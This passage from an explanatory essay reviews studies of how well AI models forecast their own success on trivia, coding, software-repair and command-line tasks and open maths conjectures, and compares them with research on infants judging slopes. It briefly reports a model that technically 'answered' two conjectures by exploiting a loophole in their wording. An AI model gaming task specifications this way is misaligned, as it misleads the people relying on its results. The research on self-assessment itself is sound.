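| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
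| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia gave well-calibrated P(IK) values on trivia, but on new tasks they were often badly calibrated and mostly too low. On arithmetic, the model was better at distinguishing the sums it could do from those it couldn't than it was at making the same distinction on trivia, yet its Brier score was worse because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to almost everything and had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

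More varied training helped even on the maths problems, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident on them. The Brier scores on those problems look better than they should, because the model failed the great majority of them and low forecasts usually scored well. So a model's forecasts on unfamiliar work can be wrong in either direction.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model forecast whether it would answer a question correctly, answered it, and then rated its confidence in the answer. On maths, Sonnet's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while its ratings of finished answers reached 0.79. GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.72 to 0.75. On logic questions, Sonnet's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.77 before answering to 0.70 after. A good score for confidence in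 finished answers is therefore weak evidence that the same model forecasts well.

Kale measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts the forecasts into ten bands and averages the gaps between forecast and result:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_k - \bar y_k \rvert$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in band $k$, $\bar p_k$ their average and $\bar y_k$ the success rate. GPT-5.4's error on maths was 0.38 before answering and 0.32 after. Both figures probably make the model look worse than it is, because Kale chose the questions so that neither successes nor failures made up more than 65% of the set. A model that solves 95% of school maths problems and forecasts 95% for each is perfectly calibrated, but if a researcher discards successes until they make up 65% of the set, its forecasts look 30 points too high. The AUROC doesn't have this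 problem, because it compares successes with failures regardless of how many there are of each.

### Forecasts on 1,140 Python tasks

The first experiment by Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 short programming tasks. Each task is to write one Python function, given a description, the libraries to use and an example. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

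The prompt encouraged caution but didn't mention overconfidence. It told the model that it might have to solve the problem later, that failure would be "a very costly mistake", and that it should consider very carefully whether it could succeed. Every model still forecast a higher success rate than it achieved. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

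More capable models weren't generally better at predicting their own success. Claude was the only family whose more capable models were less overconfident and discriminated better, but most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

Claude's overconfidence could have fallen without any improvement in its self-assessment. A model that forecast 80% for every task would be overconfident by 40 points if it solved 40% of them, but by only 20 points if it solved 60%. Overconfidence showed no trend in the Llama and GPT families, so their forecasts presumably rose along with their success rates. Claude's rising AUROC is better evidence that its self-assessment improved, because solving more tasks doesn't automatically raise AUROC.

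### Why hidden reasoning had to be off

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment because several of the newer models could have used it to write and check a whole function.

In an experiment in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote solutions to maths problems. The experimenters then showed it longer and longer portions of each solution and asked each time whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the portions grew, its answers moved towards its final yes or no. The experiment tracked how settled the judgement was rather than how accurate it was, but it shows that a forecast made after reasoning depends partly on the reasoning.

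Switching the reasoning off also prevents useful thinking that doesn't involve doing the task. A sensible person who has to say whether they can do a job first considers similar jobs and where this one could go wrong. The models attempted the tasks with reasoning off too, which most users of a reasoning model wouldn't choose for hard problems, so the results don't measure how overconfident they are in normal use.

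The wording of the prompt may also have inflated these models' overconfidence. They were asked about "a single attempt" and weren't told that hidden reasoning would be off, so a reasoning model could have been forecasting its usual performance. The prompt in the later contract experiment did rule out written reasoning. The wording can't fully explain the overconfidence, because models with no hidden reasoning to switch off were overconfident too.

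Kale instead left most settings at their defaults and told the models not to solve the problem. This is closer to normal use, but the models could have solved the problem anyway.

### People and models on the same questions

It is hard to say whether any of this is bad without knowing how people would do. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave the same questions to people and to chatbots. In three of their five studies, participants forecast their own score after a short practice round with feedback, then answered the questions without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. (The other two were about American football results and Oscar winners, and had no such forecast.)

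In the first study, 164 people tried to recognise 20 quick sketches. In the second, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, and in the third, another 110 answered 30 questions about an unnamed American university. Each chatbot attempted the sketch task 30 times and each of the other two tasks 100 times. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the versions differ somewhat between studies. Each cell gives the average forecast, average score and average estimate afterwards.

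| | 20 sketches | 22 trivia questions | 30 university questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 / 12.4 / 12.9 | 11.2 / 11.5 / 9.7 | 18.0 / 15.5 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 / 12.5 / 16.1 | 17.1 / 13.8 / 17.2 | 22.7 / 16.3 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 10.0 / 0.9 / 14.4 | 14.8 / 9.8 / 16.5 | 17.8 / 16.7 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 14.1 / 16.2 / 15.1 | 18.9 / 19.3 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 14.8 / 13.2 / 13.7 | 18.0 / 14.1 / 17.5 |

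People were overconfident by about 4 percentage points on the sketches and 8 on the university questions, and slightly underconfident on the trivia. ChatGPT was overconfident by 4 points on the sketches, 21 on the university questions and 15 on the trivia. Sonnet was underconfident by 9 points on the trivia and 1 on the university questions.

These averages make people's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because some people guessed too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancelled. The typical person's forecast was off by 3.5 questions on the trivia and 4.8 on the university set. A hundred runs of one chatbot are more like one person taking the test a hundred times, so a shared bias stays in the average. Sonnet's typical forecast was closer than people's on both sets, off by 2.2 questions on the trivia and 1.1 on the university set. ChatGPT's was about as close as people's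 on the trivia and further off on the university questions.

Another problem is that both question sets offered two choices, so guessing would earn about 11 out of 22 or 15 out of 30. People scored barely above that, and Haiku scored below it on the university set. A participant who planned to guess and forecast half marks would have forecast their score very accurately. The sketch task tested a real skill. On that task, people and ChatGPT were about equally overconfident, while Gemini expected to recognise ten sketches in 20 but recognised fewer than one.

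Gemini then estimated that it had recognised 14. ChatGPT's estimates also got worse after the sketches, while people's got better. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from how the task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind. The trivia results don't fit this explanation well, because both Claude models' estimates improved after answering and people's didn't. Kale's finding that models usually judge better after answering is also evidence against it, though those models were newer and rated one answer at a time.

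Cash and colleagues don't provide a human baseline for predicting which tasks one will get right, because their participants forecast a total score and rated individual answers only after giving them. On the sketches, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. On the trivia, the AUROC was 0.50 for people and between 0.48 and 0.65 for the models. Barkan and colleagues note that the models' scores are comparable to those in their own coding experiment, but this compares ratings of finished answers with forecasts.

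The babies are a closer match than the adults on this point because they decided about each slope before acting. We still can't use their rough AUROCs to rank them against chatbots, because the score depends on which slopes or questions are chosen.

### How general the overconfidence is

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, reports that smaller models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks. Newer results fit this pattern. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model was overconfident before starting command-line tasks, the best of them by 13 to 15 points. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger gap on open maths problems.

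Any forecaster whose estimates respond too weakly to difficulty would become more overconfident as tasks get harder. Suppose a model's average forecast is $0.4 + 0.5q$, where $q$ is its true success rate on a set of tasks. On an easy set with $q = 0.9$, it forecasts 85% and is underconfident by 5 points. At $q = 0.8$, its average forecast is exactly right. On a hard set with $q = 0.4$, it forecasts 60% and is overconfident by 20 points. The same model could therefore appear underconfident, accurate or overconfident, depending on which tasks were chosen.

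BigCodeBench gives every model the same tasks, so the test is harder for a weak model than for a strong one, and comparing their overconfidence mixes differences in self-knowledge with differences in ability. Adolph avoided this problem by first finding each infant's borderline slope and then setting the test slopes relative to it.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that most studies link larger size to better self-monitoring, but those studies cover either very small models or large commercial ones of undisclosed size. Barkan and colleagues' results go against this trend in two of three model families.

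Some of the poor discrimination may come from how researchers ask for confidence ratings. According to one study in the survey, when models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, over 75% of the ratings fall on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 works better. A model that gives a rating of 90% for nearly everything gets an AUROC close to 0.5, even if it has more information than its ratings show.

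In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) suspected that confidence was the wrong thing to ask models about. They had 12 models do 38 kinds of task and then rate, among other things, how much effort the task had taken and how able they were to do it. The best rating for each model predicted failure better than confidence did, by 7 to 10 AUROC points on average. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the best of seven ratings, picked after seeing the results, couldn't do worse than confidence. But effort repeatedly came out ahead, which luck alone wouldn't produce.

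They also tested this before the attempt by letting models decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35% after reflecting on its confidence and 39% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to 53.0%. Its ratings before the task helped predict which questions it would fail, but it hardly ever declined those questions. In the contract experiment, decisions roughly followed the stated probabilities, so how closely decisions match forecasts can differ between models and settings.

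### What short tasks can and can't show

Short tasks let researchers collect a lot of data. A baby gets fussy after a few dozen trials, whereas a model can forecast its success on over a thousand tasks and attempt each one many times. Repeated attempts let researchers compare a single forecast with the model's success rate on that task, as Kadavath and colleagues could with 30 answers to each question. With one attempt per task, as in the coding experiment, researchers can check only whether forecasts of, say, 70% were right on average.

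Running more short tasks with the same model won't settle whether its forecasts reflect its own ability or only how hard the tasks look.

Short tasks also can't test how a model allows for errors that build up over many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model succeeds at each with probability 0.97, and one failure ruins the job. The model's chance of finishing is $0.97^{20}$, about 54%. If it estimates its chance at each step as 0.99, it is overconfident by only 2 percentage points per step, but multiplying correctly gives a forecast of 82% for the job. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true chance may be higher than 54%, and a good forecast must also account for those repairs.

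## AI forecasts on long tasks and open problems

A model cannot finish a long software task in its hidden reasoning, because it has to open files and run programs to do the work. Researchers can therefore leave the reasoning on, as most users do, and still get a forecast made before the model has done the task.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes that programmers made to real software. For each task, an agent gets a project's files and a description of the change, then writes a patch (a set of code edits), which hidden tests check. The average task requires about 107 lines of edits across four files, and an attempt can take 15 minutes. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. All three were among the strongest models at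 the start of 2026.

A second copy of the agent's model made the forecasts. Before the work began, this copy could read the task and the project's files but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it read the agent's log a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch but still couldn't run the code. Each cell below gives the average forecast and the AUROC, and the column headings give the true success rates.

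| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
| A quarter through | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| Three quarters through | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| Finished patch | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Finished patch, told to find bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |

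Before starting work, every model was overconfident by at least 35 points. Gemini forecast close to 100% for nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.77 was almost the same as the 0.78 it would have got by always answering 100%. It resembles a new walker who sets off down almost every slope, and its forecasts give very little information about any particular task. GPT and Claude did better, with Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.34, but always answering 50% would have given them a better score of 0.25.

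These gaps are for models from early 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that succeeds 80% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 20 points, even if it is poor at judging its own ability.

### Judging a finished patch

In this experiment, all three models discriminated slightly better before the work than after it, by 0.02 to 0.09, although we would expect a forecaster to do better after seeing the finished work.

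The evidence for this is weak. With only 35 successes and 65 failures, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals overlap just as much. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that no single difference is statistically significant and rely on all three being in the same direction. But if the stage made no difference, three models would still agree in direction one time in four, and chance agreement is more likely here because all three models faced the same 100 tasks.

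A plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecast before the work began was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know an exact internal name that it couldn't look up. The reviewer of the finished patch thought the logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

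The ban on running code probably affected the result too. A human reviewer who doubted the internal name would start the browser and try the setting. Without running the code, a reviewer can only judge whether the patch looks right, and a capable model's failed patches usually look right. The result therefore applies to reviewing code by reading it, and may not hold for an agent that can test its own work.

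Overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 points in every model when the prompt first told the reviewer to look for bugs and then asked for a probability. For example, one patch that failed had added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would drop the field before anyone saw it, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

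A reviewer can become less overconfident by finding real faults or just by lowering every forecast. To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell on good and bad patches. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on both, 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, and its AUROC didn't improve. Subtracting a constant from every forecast would have worked as well without the longer review, which took nearly twice as many steps and cost \$0.52 per patch instead of \$0.23.

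Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Here the search for bugs seems to have turned up real information, and AUROC rose for both models. These differences could be luck, since neither is statistically significant by the usual standard.

For GPT, a standard statistical correction fitted to the ordinary reviews cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, nearly all the corrected forecasts must lie close to 35%. They would be accurate on average but of little help in choosing which patches to accept.

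To test whether the reviewers favoured their own model's work, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks, so the pattern can be explained without assuming that either model overrated or underrated its own work.

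### Confidence while the work is under way

An agent that noticed early that it was failing could stop and avoid wasted work. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, forecasts fell as the work went on, in successful attempts as well as failed ones. Claude's fell the most, from 58% to 17%, and dropped slightly further on the tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on the others (38 points). Stopping the agent whenever its forecast fell would therefore have ended attempts that were going to succeed.

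Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in their third experiment, which used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier collection of software repairs. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call, and again after submitting its work, it had to estimate its own chance of success. The researchers told each agent that some tasks might be impossible and that it would be judged on the accuracy of its estimates, not on whether it succeeded.

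All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. The short coding tasks could not test whether such reasoning helps, because hidden reasoning had to be off.

The Sonnet models' discrimination rose over the first few calls and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, which at first separated the two groups. But confidence on the tasks they would fail kept rising until the groups were hard to tell apart. Suppose a model starts at 70% confidence on both kinds of task. After ten calls it might be at 88% on the ones it will solve and 74% on the others, and after 50 calls at 92% and 89%. Discrimination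 recovered in several Sonnet models when they reviewed their submitted work for the final estimate.

Part of this pattern comes from how Barkan and colleagues handled finished tasks. When a model submitted early, they carried its last estimate forward to the end, so the late changes come only from tasks the model was still working on, which are probably the harder ones. The rise in confidence may therefore occur mostly in agents that have been stuck for a long time.

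Claude models thus gained confidence in the study where an agent rated its own progress, and lost it in the study where a fresh copy read another agent's unfinished log. The models and tasks also differed, but the viewpoint may matter more. The fresh copy was told to consider whether the approach was sound and to look for signs of confusion. Most long logs contain errors and dead ends, so a reader who looks for confusion will find some. When another copy of Claude saw the finished patch without the log, the average forecast rose from 17% back to 61%, which suggests that the log was lowering it. Asking a working agent and an observer about the same attempts would show how much the viewpoint matters, but neither team did this.

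In a third study, *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five openly available models answer hard research questions by searching the web, and asked the working agent for its confidence at every step. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% by the end, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded. An agent rating its own work can therefore lose confidence as it proceeds, so the viewpoint can't be the full explanation.

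The halfway ratings were also poor at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of at most 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the end. Li and colleagues trace this to agents changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The last search combined clues the agent had tried separately and led it to the man's page, and it finished at 95%. Its first ratings were about searches it soon abandoned. On the hardest set of web questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5.

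An agent that edits files can't change direction so freely, because its earlier commands have already altered the system. Confidence halfway through a task should therefore predict success better, and on command-line tasks it did, with three of the models reaching AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Those scores are well above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for their observers on software tasks, so the type of work doesn't fully explain the difference between the two earlier studies.

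For web research, stopping an agent early because its confidence is low is almost useless. Of the attempts with confidence below 90% at the halfway point, 64% would have failed, compared with 62% of all attempts. Letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low worked better for the same number of steps. All these studies relied on prompts alone, whereas *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent to forecast at each step whether it will eventually succeed.

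The strong final ratings in web research also count against a general rule that less information improves forecasts. An agent that finds a page matching every clue has checked its answer, which the reviewers of software patches couldn't do.

### Small and large models at the command line

*Blind Spots* compares a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones that can run on an ordinary computer, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest openly available models, and Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B after further training for command-line work. The tasks include configuring a server or repairing a project by typing commands. The TBLite set has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89.

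The models saw only the description of each task before they gave a probability of success. The researchers averaged five forecasts per task. They measured success over up to 32 attempts, which gave them a reasonable estimate of each model's real chance on each task. In the table, the average forecast is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

| | Success, TBLite | Forecast | Overconfidence | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Forecast | Overconfidence |
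|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

Qwen, the weakest model, gave a slightly higher average forecast than Tmax, which was made by training Qwen further. The extra training raised the success rate on TBLite by 13 points, so if forecasts followed ability, Tmax's would have been higher.

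Individual tasks show both good and bad self-assessment. On a task about registering a machine-learning model, Qwen forecast an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. On another, about secure connections to a server, both models forecast 88%, but GLM succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did.

All three models' forecasts fell on the harder set by nearly as much as their success rates did. Tmax's success rate dropped by 24 points and its forecast by about 21 or 22. The forecasts therefore tracked the change in difficulty between these two sets well, and most of the overconfidence was a constant amount present in both. This is a much less serious problem than Gemini's forecast of 99% for everything. However, these averages don't show whether a model can predict which tasks within a set it will fail.

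### Conjectures that a model expected to solve

In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model was to choose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, half of them fairly obscure and half moderately well known. It gave a probability for each, then worked on all 100 until the start of September, using web search, computation and other copies of itself as reviewers.

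The main count excludes thirteen problems. Eight had already been solved when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model solved while compiling the list. Three had no clear true-or-false statement. The model answered the last two correctly as written, but its answers exploited a missing condition. In one, the wording allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the central equation true of everything.

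The model solved nine of the remaining 87 conjectures, or 10.3%. Proof-checking software verified each solution, though in some cases it assumed known geometric results that weren't yet in its library. It is remarkable that an AI system settled nine open conjectures in three weeks, but the model's forecasts averaged a 61.7% chance of success, which implied about 54 solutions.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
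|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The forecasts were far too high in every band, but the model solved a larger share of the problems it rated highly. The AUROC was 0.714. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, it solved four, compared with five of the other 70. The model's ranking would therefore have helped a mathematician limited to 17 attempts choose which problems to try.

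That ranking is less certain than it looks. One line of argument settled three linked problems and another settled two, so the nine solutions came from about six separate ideas. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. They also don't specify how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it spent more on problems it had rated more likely to be solved, its forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling.

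Even a good ranking of the problems improves the Brier score little here once the average forecast is right. The model's forecasts scored 0.351. Lowering each one by the average error of 51 points would bring the score to about 0.087, though some forecasts would fall just below zero. Forecasting 10.3% for every problem, which is the share the model solves, would score 0.093.

Many of the failures were near misses in which the model reduced a conjecture to a smaller claim, treated that claim as a detail, and then failed to prove it. This happened with its only 90% forecast, where it couldn't prove a set of inequalities. In another case, which it had forecast at 85%, the whole conjecture reduced to the signs of two quantities. A person planning a proof can make the same mistake, because the hard part of a problem often looks routine beforehand.

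### Choosing by one's own estimates

The model picked these conjectures because it thought it could solve them, which would produce some overconfidence even if its estimates were right on average. To see why, write $q$ for the true chance of solving a problem and $\hat q = q + \varepsilon$ for the model's estimate, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero at every level of $q$. The model keeps the problems with estimates of at least 50%. For those, the average overestimate is

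$$E[\hat q - q \mid \hat q \ge 0.5] = E[\varepsilon \mid \hat q \ge 0.5]$$

This is greater than zero whenever errors can move a problem's estimate across the 50% line. Overestimates put some problems on the list and underestimates keep others off, so overestimates are overrepresented on the list.

A model might face 1,000 problems, with a 10% chance of solving each of 900 hard ones and a 60% chance of solving each of the 100 easier ones. It estimates 5% for nine in ten of the hard problems. For the rest, it finds an approach that looks promising but won't work, and estimates 55%. Its estimates for the hard problems therefore average 10%. For the easier problems, it estimates 50% half the time and 70% the other half, for an average of 60%. Across all 1,000 problems, its mean estimate and its expected success rate are both 15%.

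Now the model lists every problem with an estimate of 50% or above. The list includes all 100 of the easier problems and 90 hard ones. The average estimate on the list is 58%, but the model will solve only about 69 of the 190, or 36%. The model's forecasts are unbiased before selection, so selection alone causes this overconfidence of 21 points.

Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when the estimates are unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth nothing and independent estimates of their value typically miss by 1, the best-looking option will appear to be worth about 0.85 on average.

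A well-calibrated forecaster escapes the curse. In the example, every problem with an estimate of 55% really had a 10% chance, so a calibrated forecaster would have said 10% and left it off the list. Being right on average over all problems is easier than being right on average among the problems to which one gives 55%, and only the second protects against selection. In practice, it means pulling high estimates down towards the usual success rate, and pulling harder when the estimates are noisy. If $\mu$ is the average chance over all problems and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences, a reasonable correction is

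$$q_{\text{corrected}} = \mu + \rho\,(\hat q - \mu)$$

With an average chance of 5% and half the variation due to noise, an estimate of 62% becomes about 34%.

Selection probably explains only part of the gap between forecast and result in the conjecture study. The model expected about 54 solutions and found nine. If its estimates had been unbiased across all the problems it considered, it must have underestimated the number it could solve among those it passed over by 45. But if its ranking was at all informative, its success rate on those problems would be lower than on the ones it chose. At a rate of 5%, it would have to have passed over 900 problems and given each a zero chance of success.

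The results on software tasks were similar. Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks at random, so the models could not choose which to attempt, and the forecasts were still at least 35 points too high. Adolph's experimenters also chose the slopes. A child at a playground or an agent with a long list of possible jobs chooses what to try, and is likely to misjudge its ability on those choices by more than such tests suggest.

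### When the tests are wrong

A baby who falls on a slope has clearly failed, but a software agent that fails a test may have done the job correctly. If $r$ is the share of attempts in which the tests reject correct work and $a$ is the share in which they accept faulty work, then

$$\text{measured overconfidence} = \text{real overconfidence} + r - a$$

A model looks more overconfident than it is when the tests are too strict, and less when they are too lenient.

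SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues used, has a serious problem with strict tests. *SWE-bench Verified*, a reference page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors. The real figure seems to be higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models couldn't solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks that weren't reviewed.

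In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so an agent can fix the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another, the tests check three separate repairs, but the description mentions only one. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance on such a task may correctly judge its ability to make the described repair but overestimate its chance of passing the tests.

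OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or task descriptions from memory. Remembered answers raise the success rate on these tasks, so a model may look less overconfident on them than it would on unfamiliar work.

The Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and the tests can't be the cause. Each attempt has one result, whether the model makes its forecast after the first tool call or the fiftieth, so any change in overconfidence during an attempt must come from the forecasts.

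SWE-bench Pro, which Kaddour and colleagues used, was no better. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken, and every model solved all 30 but got no credit for them, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. The models' forecasts before starting work were 70%, 99% and 64%, so all three would still be overconfident, though GPT and Claude by only 5 and 7 percentage points.

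That assumption is far too generous, because it means the models solved every broken task when they solved at most half of the others. If they did equally well on both kinds, their true success rates would be 50%, 31% and 39%, and their overconfidence would be 20, 68 and 25 points. Even this may be generous, because a later model passed 80.3% of the public tasks and so passed at least a third of the broken ones.

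Strict tests also make discrimination look worse because they count some good work as failure. If 15 of GPT's 65 recorded failures were actually successes, and it had rated them like its other successes, the AUROC of its forecasts before the work would be about 0.66 instead of 0.62, which is still well short of reliable.

Some tests err in the other direction and let incomplete repairs through. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro named such weak tests as the most common flaw in 9.4% of tasks. METR (2026) paid maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches written by AI models, and the maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the tests. The forecasting prompts covered only whether the patch would fix the problem, which is a lower standard than a maintainer's. But someone who hears "90% likely to succeed" and expects ready-to-use code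 would find these models more overconfident than their test results suggest.

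## Infants followed over weeks of crawling and walking

For her 1997 monograph, Adolph followed infants from their first week of crawling until several weeks after they began to walk. She tested them repeatedly on the adjustable ramp so she could see each child's judgement change, which one-time tests can't show.

Adolph (2008) summarises the results in *Learning to Move*. In their first weeks of crawling, infants plunged straight down slopes too steep for them. Over the following weeks, they came to refuse these slopes and crawl down only those within their ability. When they began to walk, they again attempted slopes that were too steep for them.

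The infants' ability was also changing during those weeks. Suppose a crawler's borderline slope is 14 degrees in her second week and 24 degrees in her tenth. Trying a 20-degree slope is an error in the second week but a sensible decision in the tenth. If she only grew warier of steep slopes, she would make fewer errors but would also turn down the 20-degree slope she can now manage. Adolph (2019), in *An Ecological Approach to Learning in (Not and) Development*, reports that experienced crawlers and walkers updated their decisions from session to session as their bodies grew and their skill improved.

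Some experienced crawlers became so wary of falling that they avoided slopes they had crawled down in earlier weeks. If researchers counted only attempts on risky slopes, these infants would look like excellent judges, even though they had become less accurate about safe slopes. The crawlers in the 2008 experiment may have been at the same stage, since they refused a quarter of the slopes 10 degrees shallower than their limit.

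### Practice on the ramp and practice at home

Repeated testing gave the infants practice on slopes, which might itself have improved their judgement. Adolph therefore compared them with infants who had been crawling or walking for as long but had little or no experience of the laboratory slopes. The two groups behaved alike, so both had apparently learned to judge slopes from ordinary movement around the home.

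Infants' behaviour on slopes changed a great deal over weeks of everyday crawling or walking, but little over dozens of trials in one afternoon. Beginners who fell on early trials were no more careful on later ones, according to Adolph's 2019 review, and experienced infants were as careful on their first trial as on their last.

*Change in action* (Gill, Adolph and Vereijken, 2009) randomly assigned how much practice infants got on slopes, which the monograph couldn't do with crawling or walking experience. Its 25 infants were about 15 months old and had been walking for 3.7 months on average. Thirteen had ten sessions on slopes over about three weeks, and the other 12 had only the first and last sessions.

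Gill and colleagues studied how infants walk down slopes they can manage. Gravity speeds up a walker on every downhill step, and a toddler who doesn't brake ends up running with the torso ahead of the feet. Infants can brake by taking shorter or slower steps. The infants began adjusting before stepping onto the slope, so they were planning for it rather than reacting to it. Braking improved quickly after the first session in both groups.

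The extra sessions therefore seem to have added little, but the evidence for this is limited. The first session lasted two hours, so the control group had also practised on slopes. With 12 or 13 infants in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. A child can also learn to brake on manageable slopes without getting better at recognising slopes that are too steep.

### Looking, touching and trying other ways down

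As infants' decisions improved, they also became more selective about when to investigate a slope. In *Exploration in the service of prospective control*, Adolph, Eppler and colleagues (2000) describe how infants gather information before committing themselves, by looking from a distance, touching the surface while leaning or rocking at the edge, and trying out other positions.

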